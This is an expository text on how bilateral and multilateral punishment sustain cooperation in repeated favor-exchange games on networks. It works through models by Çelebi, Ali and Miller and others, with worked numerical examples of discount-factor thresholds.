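# Bilateral and Multilateral Enforcement of Cooperation in Repeated Games on Networks

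## What is the difference between bilateral and multilateral punishment?

Bilateral and multilateral enforcement differ in who withholds cooperation from a cheater. Both are ways for people to hold each other to their promises when no court will. Economists study them with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, so someone who cheats today can lose something later.

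Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol informally trade favors such as lifts and childcare, and Alice refuses Bob a favor she could easily do. Under bilateral punishment, Bob stops helping Alice, but Carol continues to, even if Carol has heard about the refusal. Under multilateral punishment, Carol stops as well. Alice then loses two partners instead of one, so if she anticipates this, she has more reason to help Bob. Many papers call multilateral punishment community enforcement or third-party punishment, because people outside the dispute, like Carol, also punish.

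### Why anyone does a favor at all

*Substitutability in Favor Exchange* (Çelebi, 2024) models a favor as a game in which one player asks for help and the other either helps or refuses. Helping gives the asker a value v and costs the helper c, where v is greater than c. If the helper refuses, both get 0, at least when no court is involved. If v is 5 and c is 2, each favor leaves the pair 3 better off in total, but the helper loses 2. If Alice and Bob were to meet only once, Alice would refuse to help Bob, and he would refuse in her place.

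Repetition changes this because a refusal now leads to losses later. The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they care about later rounds. A payoff of 1 next period is worth δ today, and the same payoff two periods away is worth δ². A payoff of 1 in every period from the next one onward is therefore worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 at δ = 0.9 and 1 at δ = 0.5. The factor δ/(1 − δ) appears in nearly every condition for cooperation because it converts a relationship's payoff per period into the present value of its whole future.

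δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues for another period, as Wolitzky (2022) notes in *Cooperation in Repeated Games, Communities, and Networks*, a set of lectures at MIT. Under either reading, cooperation requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they did, nobody would help in that round, so nobody would have anything to lose by refusing to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

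The simplest way to punish defection through future play is the grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Wolitzky works through it for the prisoner's dilemma, where both players choose at once. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and someone who defects on a cooperator gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Defecting against a grim trigger yields 2 today and 0 afterward. Cooperating yields 1 in every period, for a total of 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means δ is at least one half. The threat must also be credible, and it is, because once each player expects the other to defect forever, defecting gives 0 and cooperating gives −1.

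Game theorists call a pair of strategies that passes both checks an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium requires that no player gain by changing strategy alone. A subgame perfect equilibrium requires the same after every possible history, including those in which someone has already cheated, which rules out empty threats. Neither condition implies that people will cooperate, since defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the two players are. In this literature, a punishment "enforces" cooperation if it makes cooperation one of the outcomes that self-interested players could settle on.

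The grim trigger also applies to favors, with one adjustment because Bob and Alice do not move at the same time. When Bob asks for a favor, Alice compares the cost c she would save by refusing with δ/(1 − δ) times her average net benefit per period from a partner like Bob, which is the value of the favors she receives minus the cost of the favors she does.

### What a strategy may depend on

With more than two people, it matters who deals with whom. A network consists of players and the links between them, where each link joins two partners. A player's neighbors are the players they are linked to, and a player's degree is their number of neighbors. Alice, Bob and Carol form a triangle, so each has degree two. In each period of Çelebi's model, it is randomly determined who needs a favor and which neighbors can provide it. One of those neighbors then plays the game with the person in need.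 Players see only what happens in their own dealings.

A player's history is everything the player has seen so far, and a strategy assigns an action to every possible history. The bilateral history of Alice and Carol contains only the periods in which they dealt with each other and what each of them did. Çelebi calls a set of strategies "measurable with respect to bilateral histories" if each player's conduct toward a partner depends only on the bilateral history with that partner.

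In plain words, imagine two different pasts. In one, everybody has always helped everybody. In the other, Alice has refused Bob ten times but has never refused Carol. What has passed between Alice and Carol is identical in both. If Carol's strategy is bilateral, she must treat Alice identically too. A bilateral equilibrium is then an equilibrium in which every player's strategy passes this test. (Çelebi uses sequential equilibrium, the relative of subgame perfection for players who see only part of what goes on.)

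Carol's conduct is bilateral as long as she acts the same whether or not Alice turned Bob away, even if she saw it happen. Because Carol is free to act on anything she has seen, bilateral punishment is an equilibrium only if she can do no better than to ignore it. Bilateral punishment also need not be grim (permanent), because Bob could refuse Alice three times and then forgive her.

Multilateral enforcement fails the test. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) describes it as the class of schemes in which conduct toward one player affects cooperation with others. Failing the test is a little broader than punishing, since Carol would also fail it if she rewarded Alice for snubbing Bob. To count as enforcement, the response must punish defection. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992), an early and much-cited treatment, describes this as a case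 where "defection against one agent causes sanction by others."

In *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, Ali and Miller (2016) calculate how much the extra sanction can add in a triangle much like this one. Each pair meets at random moments, λ times a year on average. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort a, which lowers their own payoff by a² and raises the other's by a + a². When both work, each nets a. Someone who shirks while the partner works gets a + a², an immediate gain of a². If only the victim reacts, the shirker loses a at every future meeting with the victim, a loss with a present value of λa/r, where r is the yearly discount rate. Cooperation holds as long as a² is no greater than λa/r, so effort can be at most λ/r. If the third person learns of the shirking at once and also withdraws for good, the loss doubles and the maximum rises to 2λ/r. With one meeting a year per pair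 and a discount rate of 10 percent, the maximum effort is 10 under bilateral enforcement and 20 under multilateral enforcement with instant news.

The difference is clearest when two players have no future together. In the model of Shichijo's *Third person enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma game* (2019), two players meet exactly once, and afterward each deals only with a third. Bilateral punishment is impossible because the two never meet again. Shichijo finds that they can still cooperate because of what the third player may do to them afterward. The third player never sees the first meeting, so they can learn of any cheating only from how the other two behave later.

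### Three things that resemble multilateral enforcement

Large groups often play a single joint game. Firms that sell into one market all face the same price, and villagers who share a water source all drink the same pollution. If the price falls or the water goes bad, everybody can respond by giving up restraint. This differs from a community punishing a cheat because everyone is a party to the game, so nobody is acting on a wrong done to someone else. The information problem is also different. All the players in a joint game receive the same news, but they can learn little from it about any one player. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the field, reports that when signals are noisy and rewards and punishments fall on everyone alike, cooperation survives only if the players' impatience, 1 − δ, shrinks almost exponentially as the group grows. In pairwise dealings,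 each player sees exactly what the partner did but can't see what happens in other pairs.

A court can also punish Alice with a fine. Çelebi models this as a penalty γ, smaller than c, for refusing to help. With c = 2 and a fine of 1.5, Alice still gains 0.5 by refusing, so the fine alone does not make her help. But it reduces her gain enough that losing Bob outweighs it. Carol does nothing differently, so enforcement can be both bilateral and legal. Çelebi gives the medieval merchants of Genoa as an example, with courts backing up each trader's own refusal to deal again with a cheat.

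Bystanders can also punish a cheater by giving up some of their own payoff to reduce the cheater's. Evolutionary models often work this way, including *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026), where cooperators punish defectors. If the punishers' losses are large and fall mostly on one part of the population, that part may collapse, and cooperation with it. In a repeated game, by contrast, Carol punishes Alice by refusing her a favor, which saves Carol c that day. Carol also loses whatever Alice would have done for her in return, which can be a real sacrifice, but she spends nothing on harming Alice.

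### Ostracism and contagion

Multilateral punishment has two main forms, which differ in how they affect innocent players. Under ostracism, Bob and Carol both refuse to help Alice but keep helping each other. Under contagion, once Bob has been refused help, he stops helping everyone, including Carol, who then refuses anyone who asks her. In the triangle, ostracism ends two of the three relationships, while contagion ends all three.

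Contagion is a perverse way to treat Carol, but it requires very little of the players. Bob does not need to know who refused him or tell anyone about it, because his own refusals spread the damage until it reaches Alice. Ostracism requires people to tell the guilty from the innocent. In the markets that Ali and Miller model, a trader treats another as guilty after being cheated by them or hearing a third trader name them as the culprit, and keeps dealing with everyone else. Ali and Miller call this a "personalized form of grim trigger punishment."

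### What each kind needs

Bilateral enforcement needs two people who remember how they have treated each other and expect to meet often enough for that to matter. Nobody else has to know about their dealings or respond to them, so it works the same way whether or not people in the community share information about each other.

Multilateral enforcement depends heavily on how fast news of cheating spreads. In the earlier triangle example, instant news raised the ceiling on effort from 10 to 20. If Carol instead learns that Alice cheated Bob only when she next meets Bob and he tells her, Alice may meet Carol first and cheat her too. By Ali and Miller's formula, the ceiling then drops to about 13, even if Bob always tells the truth. However often the pairs meet, it is never more than a third above the bilateral level.

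People have built institutions to spread news of cheating faster. On eBay, a buyer's bad rating of a seller reaches every later buyer. Wolitzky counts this as multilateral punishment because those later buyers, most of whom will never meet the one who left the rating, punish the seller. In the lectures, Wolitzky also describes the trade fairs of medieval Europe, where a merchant about to accept a promissory note could first ask a private judge whether the other party had left earlier notes unpaid, and refuse the trade if so. In that role the judge kept records and told merchants whom to avoid, but the merchants decided whether to trade.

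Multilateral punishment also needs people who will act on the news. Alice has done nothing to Carol and may be the best babysitter on the street. Carol will refuse to help Alice if she expects Alice to refuse to help her from now on, because a favor to Alice would then take effort and bring nothing in return. If Carol expects Alice to go on helping her as before, Bob's complaint gives her no self-interested reason to refuse.

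## Why can bilateral punishment yield either no cooperation or universal cooperation?

If Carol ignores Bob's complaint, Alice loses only her relationship with Bob when she refuses him. Whether she helps him then depends on whether the future value of that relationship outweighs the burden of one favor. In the simplest models of favor exchange, this comparison is the same for every pair of players, so either all pairs can cooperate or none can.

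### The condition for one pair

Suppose that in each period there is a probability p̂ (read "p-hat") that Bob asks Alice for a favor she can provide, and the same probability that she asks him for one he can provide. Economists call p̂ the link activation rate. On average, Alice gains p̂v from the favors she receives and loses p̂c from the favors she does, so her relationship with Bob is worth p̂(v − c) to her per period.

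When Bob asks and Alice is able to help, she weighs what refusing would save her, the cost c minus any legal penalty γ, against the present value of losing him. She helps if the saving is no larger than the loss:

c − γ ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · p̂ · (v − c)

The activation rate appears only on the right because the cost on the left is certain, with Bob already at the door, while the benefits on the right depend on how often the two will need each other again. Rare meetings therefore weaken the deterrent without reducing the temptation to defect.

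Bob's harshest punishment is to end the relationship for good, because Alice can always walk away and get nothing. If that threat does not persuade her to grant favors, a shorter break won't either. Agreeing on fewer favors would not help. If the pair granted only half of all requests, the relationship would be worth half as much to Alice, but each favor she granted would still cost her c.

Patience and frequency enter the condition as a product, so more of one can make up for less of the other. The discount factor depends on how long a period lasts. Suppose a period is a year, people discount at 10 percent a year, a favor is worth 5 and costs 1, and there is no court. A payoff next year is worth 1/1.1 of the same payoff today, so δ/(1 − δ) is 10 and the condition becomes 1 ≤ 10 × p̂ × 4. An activation rate of 1/40 is enough, so two people could enforce cooperation between themselves even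 if each expected to do the other a favor only once every forty years.

Dividing the year into months or days changes very little, because δ gets closer to 1 as p̂ gets smaller. Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, avoid choosing a period by using random meetings and a yearly discount rate, as in the triangle of the previous section. The ratio of the meeting rate to the discount rate, λ/r, then replaces δp̂/(1 − δ).

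The forty-year requirement is easy to meet only because interest is the sole reason to discount in that example. Relationships also end for reasons unrelated to cheating, and δ falls as the chance of that rises. If a third of all neighbors move away each year, δ is about 0.61, and the same pair must expect a favor in each direction roughly every six years to sustain cooperation. Bilateral enforcement is therefore harder where people come and go, or where any particular pair rarely needs favors from each other.

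### Favors that only one person can supply

Çelebi builds the activation rate out of two parts, the need for a favor and the ability to provide it. In each period a player needs a favor with probability α, and chance decides which type of favor it is. With monopolistic favors, there are as many types as players, and each player can supply only one type, with probability p in any period. Bob may be the only person in the group who can repair a boiler. Among N players, Alice needs Bob's type with probability α/N and he is able to provide it with probability p, so

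p̂ = αp/N

In the earlier draft of the paper, Çelebi illustrates this with a group of three people, also named Alice, Bob and Carol, where the rate is αp/3. Carol has no effect on it. If Alice is on good terms with Carol, she needs Bob just as often, since Carol cannot repair a boiler. If Alice falls out with Bob, her boiler stays broken however many other friends she has. The link between Alice and Bob is therefore worth the same whatever the rest of the network looks like, and a player with d links earns

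d · p̂ · (v − c)

per period. Each additional link adds the same amount as the one before. This would not hold for favors that any partner might be able to supply, such as lending a small sum of money.

Many models leave out needs and abilities and have each link become active at random at a fixed rate. Çelebi points out that these models are equivalent to monopolistic favors, because one can choose α and p so that αp/N equals the fixed rate. This applies to several well-known papers. Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), *Social Capital and Social Quilts*, gives each link a fixed probability of being active in a period. In Lippert and Spagnolo (2004), *Networks of Relations*, all connected players play each other in every period, which is a rate of 1. In Ali and Miller's model, meetings arrive at a fixed average rate per year. A modeler who uses such a rate also assumes, perhaps unintentionally,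 that nobody can replace a lost partner.

The equivalence has limits because α and p are probabilities, so αp/N cannot exceed 1/N. Among ten players, for example, no choice of α and p produces a rate above 0.1. Higher rates also require a change in the length of the period. The condition depends only on the product of p̂ and δ/(1 − δ), which is about 9 both for a pair that plays every period with δ = 0.9 and for a pair with p̂ = 0.008 and δ = 0.9991.

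Çelebi also includes models in which a pair is drawn uniformly at random to play. Including them is right if the draw is over all possible pairs and a pair without a link does nothing when drawn. If the draw were only over existing links, each new link would make the others play less often, so the value of a link would depend on the network.

The equivalence also concerns only how often partners meet. Lippert and Spagnolo let payoffs differ from pair to pair, and Ali and Miller let partners choose how much to put at stake. Both features matter for the all-or-nothing result.

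### From one pair to everyone

Çelebi calls a network stable if, in equilibrium, players do every favor and keep every link. Proposition 1 covers the case of monopolistic favors and bilateral punishment. If c − γ is greater than [δ/(1 − δ)] · p̂ · (v − c), the only stable network is the empty one, in which nobody has any links. Otherwise the complete network, in which everybody is linked to everybody else, is stable.

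To prove that the complete network is stable when the condition holds, Çelebi has each player follow the same rule separately with each partner. The player keeps the link and helps as long as the two have always helped each other, and otherwise drops the link and refuses. Suppose Alice considers breaking the rule with Bob. If one of them has already refused the other, Bob will drop the link whatever she does, so her choice makes no difference. If neither has, she could drop the link, but she would gain nothing and lose its future value. She could also keep the link and refuse a favor, but the condition implies that she would lose at least as much as she saved.

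If Alice doesn't gain by cheating one partner, she doesn't gain by cheating several either, because the value of a link is constant. Losing Bob lowers her payoff by p̂(v − c) per period whether she has eight other partners or none. So if she refuses nine partners as they come to her, each refusal leaves her worse off, and so do all nine together.

Alice also needs some belief about dealings she can't see. In Çelebi's equilibrium, she believes that everybody has done every favor, except for any refusals she has witnessed. Her beliefs about dealings between Bob and Carol matter very little, though, because those dealings won't change how either of them treats her.

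For the other half of the proof, suppose the condition fails but some stable network contains a link between Alice and Bob. In a stable network, Alice must help the first time Bob asks. Suppose she refuses but treats everybody else as before. She saves c − γ. Nobody else reacts, because every player's strategy is bilateral, so at worst she loses her link with Bob. Since the condition fails, she saves more than she loses. She would therefore refuse, which contradicts stability. Alice and Bob could be any two players, so no stable network contains a link.

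A numerical example shows how abrupt the change is. Take ten players with α = 0.1, p = 0.8, v = 5, c = 1 and no legal penalty. On average one of the ten needs a favor in each period. The activation rate is 0.1 × 0.8/10 = 0.008, so Bob asks Alice for a favor she can do about once in 125 periods. A link is worth 0.008 × 4 = 0.032 per period to each partner, and the condition becomes

1 ≤ 0.032 · δ/(1 − δ)

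which holds when δ is at least 1/1.032, or about 0.969. At δ = 0.968, the future of a link is worth 0.968 to each partner. That falls just short of the cost of a favor, so none of the 45 pairs cooperates. At δ = 0.970 it is worth 1.035, and all 45 pairs can cooperate. If they do, the group goes from exchanging no favors to exchanging about 0.72 per period, because of a difference of 0.002 in patience.

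The threshold itself moves with the other quantities. Solving the condition for δ gives

δ ≥ (c − γ)/[c − γ + p̂(v − c)]

and the table applies this formula to the example with one change at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of a link per period, p̂(v − c) | Lowest δ at which pairs can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.969 |
| Legal penalty of 0.5 for refusing | 0.032 | 0.940 |
| Five players instead of ten | 0.064 | 0.940 |
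| Favor worth 3 instead of 5 | 0.016 | 0.984 |
| Favor costs 2 instead of 1 | 0.024 | 0.988 |

A penalty equal to half the cost of a favor helps cooperation exactly as much as halving the group, because the penalty halves the temptation to refuse and the smaller group doubles the value of a link. A higher cost makes cooperation harder because it increases the immediate gain from refusing and reduces the future value of the relationship. In every row of the table, the threshold is still the same for all pairs.

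### What "universal" means

Above the threshold, all 45 pairs can cooperate, but they don't have to. The condition for one link does not depend on which other links exist, so if one link satisfies it, so does every link in any network. Ten players can form 2⁴⁵ networks, about 35 trillion, and all of them are stable at δ = 0.970. This includes the empty network, which is stable at any level of patience because it contains no favors to refuse.

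To single out the complete network, Çelebi considers how links form. Çelebi calls a stable network strongly stable if no two players could form a link that benefits them and can be sustained, even if they may drop other links at the same time. By Corollary 1, adding a missing link raises both partners' payoffs, in the example by 0.032 per period each. Above the threshold, only the complete network is strongly stable, because any two unlinked players would gain by linking and nobody gains by dropping a link.

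Below the threshold, Alice and Bob would also both be better off if they formed a link and always helped each other. But neither would help when asked, so the link could not last, and the empty network is strongly stable.

"All pairs will cooperate" is thus a stronger prediction than "all pairs can", because it assumes that any two people who would gain from a relationship find each other and start one. This is plausible for ten neighbors but less plausible for a town of 10,000 sufficiently patient people, where everyone would have 9,999 partners.

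Actual favor networks match neither extreme. Çelebi cites data on 72 Indian villages, averaging more than 900 inhabitants, where most people have at least one partner for exchanging favors and more than 95 percent have fewer than five. One response is to start from the case where bilateral punishment fails. Jackson and colleagues assume that any two people meet too rarely to sustain exchange on their own, and *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (2023), which uses a simplified version of their model, keeps that assumption. Çelebi instead calls the jump from no cooperation to universal cooperation "sharp and unrealistic," offers it as a reason why earlier work favored multilateral punishment, and attributes it to the assumption that partners are irreplaceable. But the jump also depends on several other assumptions, and relaxing almost any of them yields an outcome between the extremes,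 even when partners remain just as hard to replace.

### Pairs that differ

Letting some pairs meet more often than others removes the jump. Suppose the ten players live in two hamlets of five. People in the same hamlet ask each other for help at a rate of 0.012, and people in different hamlets at a rate of 0.008, with v = 5 and c = 1 as before. At δ = 0.96, future cooperation between two people in the same hamlet is worth 24 × 0.012 × 4 = 1.15, which is more than the cost of a favor. Between people in different hamlets, it is worth only 0.77. Bilateral punishment can therefore sustain cooperation in the 20 pairs within hamlets but not in the 25 pairs between them.

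As patience rises, cooperation now comes in two steps, at δ = 0.954 and δ = 0.969. If all 45 pairs had different rates, cooperation would spread one pair at a time, in 45 steps. The sudden jump in Proposition 1 therefore comes from the assumption that all pairs are alike. Each pair still either cooperates or doesn't, and the links around it still don't affect which.

Partners can also differ from each other. Suppose Alice asks Bob for help at a rate of 0.012 and Bob asks Alice at a rate of only 0.004. They interact as often as a pair in the ten-player example, but Bob does most of the helping. On average he receives 0.004 × 5 = 0.020 per period and gives up 0.012, which leaves him 0.008, so he will help Alice only if δ is at least 0.992. Alice gains 0.056 per period and would help him at any δ above 0.947. The link survives only if both are willing to help, so the partner who gains less determines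 the minimum δ.

In Lippert and Spagnolo's model, each pair plays its own prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs that may differ between the two partners, so a player may be willing to cooperate with one neighbor but ready to cheat another. They measure each player's stake in a relationship as the payoff from cooperating forever minus the payoff from cheating once, after which both defect forever. Under bilateral grim trigger, a relationship lasts only if this difference is at least zero for both partners. Suppose cooperation pays each partner 1 per period and mutual defection pays 0, while a one-time cheat pays 2 to one partner and 2.5 to the other. The first is willing to cooperate if the discount factor δ is at least 0.5, but the second only if it is at least 0.6. Between these values the relationship fails because the second partner would cheat.

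Payments can partly offset a lopsided relationship. Çelebi considers a version of the game, developed for favors that several partners can supply, in which the asker pays the helper and either may fail to do their part. If Alice pays Bob 1 for each favor, his average gain rises from 0.008 to 0.020 per period, and the δ he needs falls from 0.992 to 0.980. The payment cannot be too large, because Alice would then have a reason to withhold it.

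### Favors that differ in size

In the basic model a favor is all or nothing. Ali and Miller (2013) instead let the two partners agree at each meeting on the stakes, a number φ. If both work, each gets φ. A player who shirks while the other works gets T(φ), which is more than φ. With grim trigger between the two of them, working is worthwhile as long as

T(φ) ≤ φ · (1 + λ/r)

The answer depends on how the temptation T behaves when stakes are small. Ali and Miller assume that T(φ)/φ is close to 1 at low stakes and grows without bound as the stakes rise. Whenever two people have any chance of meeting again, the right-hand side exceeds φ by some margin, so the temptation is no larger than the right-hand side if the stake is small enough. With T(φ) = φ + φ², the largest stake is λ/r, the same ceiling as for effort in the triangle. At a discount rate of 10 percent, even partners who meet once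 a century can still sustain a small stake of 0.1.

Without the assumption about small stakes, a cutoff between no cooperation and some cooperation could return. For example, if the temptation were 2φ + φ², a player who shirked at tiny stakes would get about twice as much as one who worked. Partners could then sustain stakes of λ/r − 1 if λ/r is above 1, and none otherwise.

Likewise, a smaller favor is no easier to sustain if value and cost shrink in proportion, because both sides of the one-pair condition shrink with them. It is easier to sustain if cost shrinks faster than value, as it might when the first hour of babysitting is a pleasure and the fifth is a burden. Suppose a favor of size s is worth 5s and costs s², so that a full favor, s = 1, has the value and cost in the ten-player example. At δ = 0.96 no pair can sustain the full favor, but every pair can sustain one about 81 percent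 as large. At δ = 0.9 the limit is about 34 percent. Cooperation is then universal at every level of patience, and the size of the favors depends on δ.

The cost of a favor can also vary for reasons nobody controls, such as whether Alice is on holiday when Bob needs a lift. *A model of informal favor exchange on networks* (Masson, Choi and colleagues, 2018) studies a community whose norm is to do any favor that costs less than some threshold. The community excludes anyone who refuses such a favor or fails to punish a refusal, so enforcement there is multilateral. But a pair can adopt its own cost threshold.

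Suppose each request in the ten-player example costs either 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, so that the average is still 1, and both partners observe the cost. If they do only the low-cost favors, the link is worth 0.0192 per period to each partner, which sustains those favors once δ reaches 0.912. Sustaining the high-cost favors as well requires a δ of at least 0.983. Between these two values, every pair helps when the cost is 0.2 and refuses when it is 1.8, and neither partner punishes the refusal. Some cooperation is therefore possible at a lower level of patience than when every favor costs 1, but full cooperation requires a higher one.

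### Links that cost something

In Çelebi's model links are free, so once relationships can last, a player always wants another link. Ali and Miller charge each player a one-time cost that depends on how many links the player has. They find that if the cost per link stays constant or falls as links accumulate, the complete network is best, provided linking is worthwhile at all. If the cost per link rises, the best arrangement may be a smaller group in which everybody is linked to everybody else. Their players use multilateral punishment, under which a link can also benefit others by passing on news of cheating. Under bilateral punishment a link affects only the two players it connects, which makes the calculation simpler.

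In the ten-player example with δ = 0.970, a link is worth 0.032/0.03, or about 1.07, at the outset. All 45 links are worth having if each costs 1 to set up, but none are if each costs 1.1. A constant cost therefore adds a second cutoff and keeps the all-or-nothing pattern. If instead a player's first link costs 0.2, the second 0.4, the third 0.6 and so on, the fifth costs 1 and is still worth having, but the sixth costs 1.2 and is not. If everybody stops at five partners, the group has 25 of the 45 possible links.

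Players pay this cost once, before any favors, so it does not affect their willingness to help later. The cost of maintaining a link reduces that willingness because it recurs every period. If each partner spends 0.01 per period on visits and birthday presents, a link is worth 0.022 per period instead of 0.032, and the threshold rises from 0.969 to 0.978. A player who ends a relationship no longer has to do favors or pay for upkeep, so cooperation is harder to enforce in relationships that need more upkeep.

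### Refusals that look like excuses

Çelebi assumes that both players can see whether the helper was able to do a favor. If Alice says she can't come because she is ill, Bob knows whether it is true. Without this assumption, he could not tell whether she was unwilling or unable to help, and a punishment that deters refusals would sometimes fall on people who had done nothing wrong. Çelebi omits that case because it would require a different kind of equilibrium, in which punishments occur even though nobody cheats.

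Suppose that in the ten-player example, each player still needs a particular partner's favor with probability 0.01 per period, and the partner is unable to help a fifth of the time. If Bob and Alice end their relationship for good whenever a request goes unanswered, whatever the excuse, their link breaks with probability 0.004 per period even if both help whenever they can. The relationship is worth less because it may not last, so the threshold rises from 0.969 to 0.973. The threshold is still the same for every pair, but crossing it no longer secures permanent cooperation. If all 45 pairs start out helping each other, about half of the links will be gone after 173 periods.

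## When does punishment by other partners add anything?

If only Bob can punish Alice, the most she can lose by refusing him is Bob. Now suppose that everyone sees every request and every refusal as it happens, and that a player who refuses anybody loses every partner for good. If Alice has d links and no court can fine her, she helps Bob as long as

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · d · p̂ · (v − c)

Only the right side differs from the one-pair condition, because Alice still saves the cost of one favor by refusing one person but now loses d relationships. Her neighbors together deter her as much as one partner would if that partner exchanged favors with her d times as often.

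In the ten-player example, a link is worth 0.032 per period to each partner and a favor costs 1. At δ = 0.9, the future periods of a link are worth 9 × 0.032 = 0.288 in total, so the loss Bob can threaten by leaving is much smaller than the cost of a favor. The table shows how the threat grows as more partners leave with him.

| Partners lost after one refusal | Value of their future at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ at which Alice helps |
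|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.969 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 0.864 | 0.912 |
| 4 | 1.152 | 0.887 |
| 9 | 2.592 | 0.776 |

Four partners are enough to sustain cooperation at δ = 0.9. If all ten players are linked to each other, each has nine partners to lose, and they can cooperate at any δ above about 0.776.

Jackson and colleagues start from punishments of this kind in their favor-exchange model. As Wolitzky explains, if players do a favor only when they would lose at least m links by refusing, then a network can last if and only if every player has at least m links. In the example, m is 4 at δ = 0.9, so some networks between the empty and complete ones can last. For instance, two separate groups of five could cooperate, with 20 of the 45 possible links.

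Such networks can be fragile. Suppose the ten players are in a circle, each linked to the two nearest people on either side. Everybody then has four partners, the fewest that give a player a reason to help. If one link is removed, the two people who shared it have three partners each, so they no longer have a reason to help anyone. Their remaining partners then drop below four as well, and the collapse continues until no links are left.

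The same calculation determines whether a group can expel a cheat and keep cooperating. If all ten players are linked and nine of them shun Alice, each of the nine still has eight partners, worth 2.304 at δ = 0.9, which is enough to sustain cooperation among them. In a group of five, the other four would have three partners each, which is too few. Alice loses everything in both cases and faces the same deterrent, but in the small group her refusal to help also ends cooperation among the innocent players.

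### Cheating everyone on the same day

Suppose each partner in the ten-player example still asks Alice for a favor about once in 125 periods, but all nine requests arrive in the same period. If she will lose all nine partners after a single refusal, she may as well refuse all nine requests. She then saves 9 and loses 9 × 0.288 = 2.592. Both the temptation and the punishment are nine times as large as when only Bob punished her, so the threshold is again 0.969.

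Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this problem for firms, asking whether companies that compete in several markets can keep prices high more easily than companies that meet in only one. Their "irrelevance theorem", as Wolitzky states it, assumes that the games in the different markets are identical, payoffs add up across them, and everyone observes every action.

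Let each game be the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, but cheating a cooperator now yields 1 + g instead of 2, so g measures the temptation to cheat. In one market, cooperation can last if g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). In m markets, a player who cheats does best to cheat in all of them, gaining mg. The harshest punishment is permanent defection in all of them, which takes away m in every later period. The condition becomes mg ≤ mδ/(1 − δ), and m cancels. Wolitzky notes that the same argument applies to a network in which each player plays the same game with every neighbor in every period, so a player with twenty neighbors needs the same patience as a player with one.

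Bernheim and Whinston used the theorem as a benchmark, then identified conditions under which contact in several markets does help firms collude. In the same year, Bendor and Mookherjee (1990), in *Norms, third-party sanctions, and cooperation*, reached a result parallel to the theorem for groups of people. In their model, everybody plays with everybody else in every period, and if payoffs are symmetric and separable across pairs, third-party sanctions add nothing to what each victim can do alone.

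Although losing nine partners is worse than losing one, multilateral punishment changes the outcome only when Alice would like to cheat some partners and keep the rest. If she cheats all nine, she loses all nine even when each partner punishes only for himself or herself. In the theorem's setting, the partners are alike and payoffs add, so if she gains by cheating one, she gains more by cheating all of them. Third parties matter when something makes it attractive to cheat only some partners.

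### Meeting partners one at a time

The simplest reason punishment by other partners can help is that Alice may be unable to cheat everyone at once. Wolitzky notes that when games are played one at a time, the most a player can gain by deviating doesn't depend on the number of games, but the harshest punishment still grows with it. That is why four partners were enough at δ = 0.9. Çelebi makes the same point about Bendor and Mookherjee's result, which no longer holds if each player deals with only one partner per period.

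It also explains why multilateral enforcement raised the maximum effort from 10 to 20 in Ali and Miller's triangle, where each pair met at its own random moments. If Alice had met Bob and Carol at the same moments, she could have shirked with both at once, gaining 2a² and losing 2λa/r, and the maximum would have stayed at 10.

In practice, the timing of requests often falls between these cases. If requests reach Alice in batches of k, she saves kc by refusing a batch and loses d partners, so the deterrent is d/k times as strong as the one Bob provides alone. With nine partners and batches of three, she helps if δ is at least 0.912, the same as if she had three partners whose requests came one at a time. Çelebi assumes for simplicity that at most one player needs a favor in any period. This assumption is harmless under bilateral punishment with irreplaceable partners, but under multilateral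 punishment it makes the deterrent as strong as possible, because it sets k to 1.

Punishment by other partners adds the most when people interact often but rarely with the same person. Suppose the N people in a town are randomly paired each period to play a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1 and δ = 0.99. Each person meets any given partner once every N − 1 periods on average, so each relationship is worth 99/(N − 1). In a town of 100 this is exactly 1, which is just enough for bilateral punishment to work. In a town of 1,000 it is about 0.1, which is far too little. If the whole town saw every defection and shunned the cheat, the loss would be 99 regardless of the town's size, but in few towns of 1,000 would everyone see every defection.

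Wolitzky classes one-at-a-time meetings as a form of imperfect monitoring, even when everyone sees every refusal, because Alice really chooses a plan for whoever might ask her today, such as "help Bob, refuse Carol". Others see only how she responds to the person who does ask. If she had decided to refuse everyone, they would learn it from a single refusal and could react before she had refused the rest.

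### Unequal relationships

In the earlier case where all partners meet every period and see everything, linking relationships can help if their temptations differ. At δ = 0.5, δ/(1 − δ) is 1, so a relationship can last on its own if the temptation g is at most 1. Suppose Alice and Bob have two kinds of dealings, with temptations of 0.5 and 1.3. If they are kept separate, the first can last but the second fails. If cheating in either ends both, the best deviation gains 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8 but loses future cooperation worth 2, so both can last. Economists call the unused margin in the first relationship slack. Here it is 0.5, which more than covers the shortfall of 0.3 in the second.

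If the second temptation were 1.6, the total would be 2.1, and the slack in the safe relationship would not be enough to sustain the other. Alice and Bob would then do better to keep the two separate, because tying them together would put the safe relationship at risk without saving the other.

It also has to belong to the person who is tempted. Suppose the two dealings are with different people. Alice's temptation is 0.5 with Bob and 1.3 with Carol, and Carol's temptation with Alice is also 1.3. Bob's threat to leave keeps Alice honest with Carol, but it doesn't keep Carol honest with Alice unless Carol has a safe relationship of her own with somebody who will react if she cheats Alice.

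Lippert and Spagnolo show that slack can even support a network in which no single relationship would survive alone. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol form a circle, and each has a temptation of 0.5 toward the person on the left and 1.3 toward the person on the right. Every relationship then has one partner whose temptation of 1.3 exceeds the loss of 1 from ending it, so all three fail under bilateral punishment. Under multilateral punishment, each player compares a gain of 1.8 from cheating both neighbors with a loss of 2 from ending both relationships, so all three hold.

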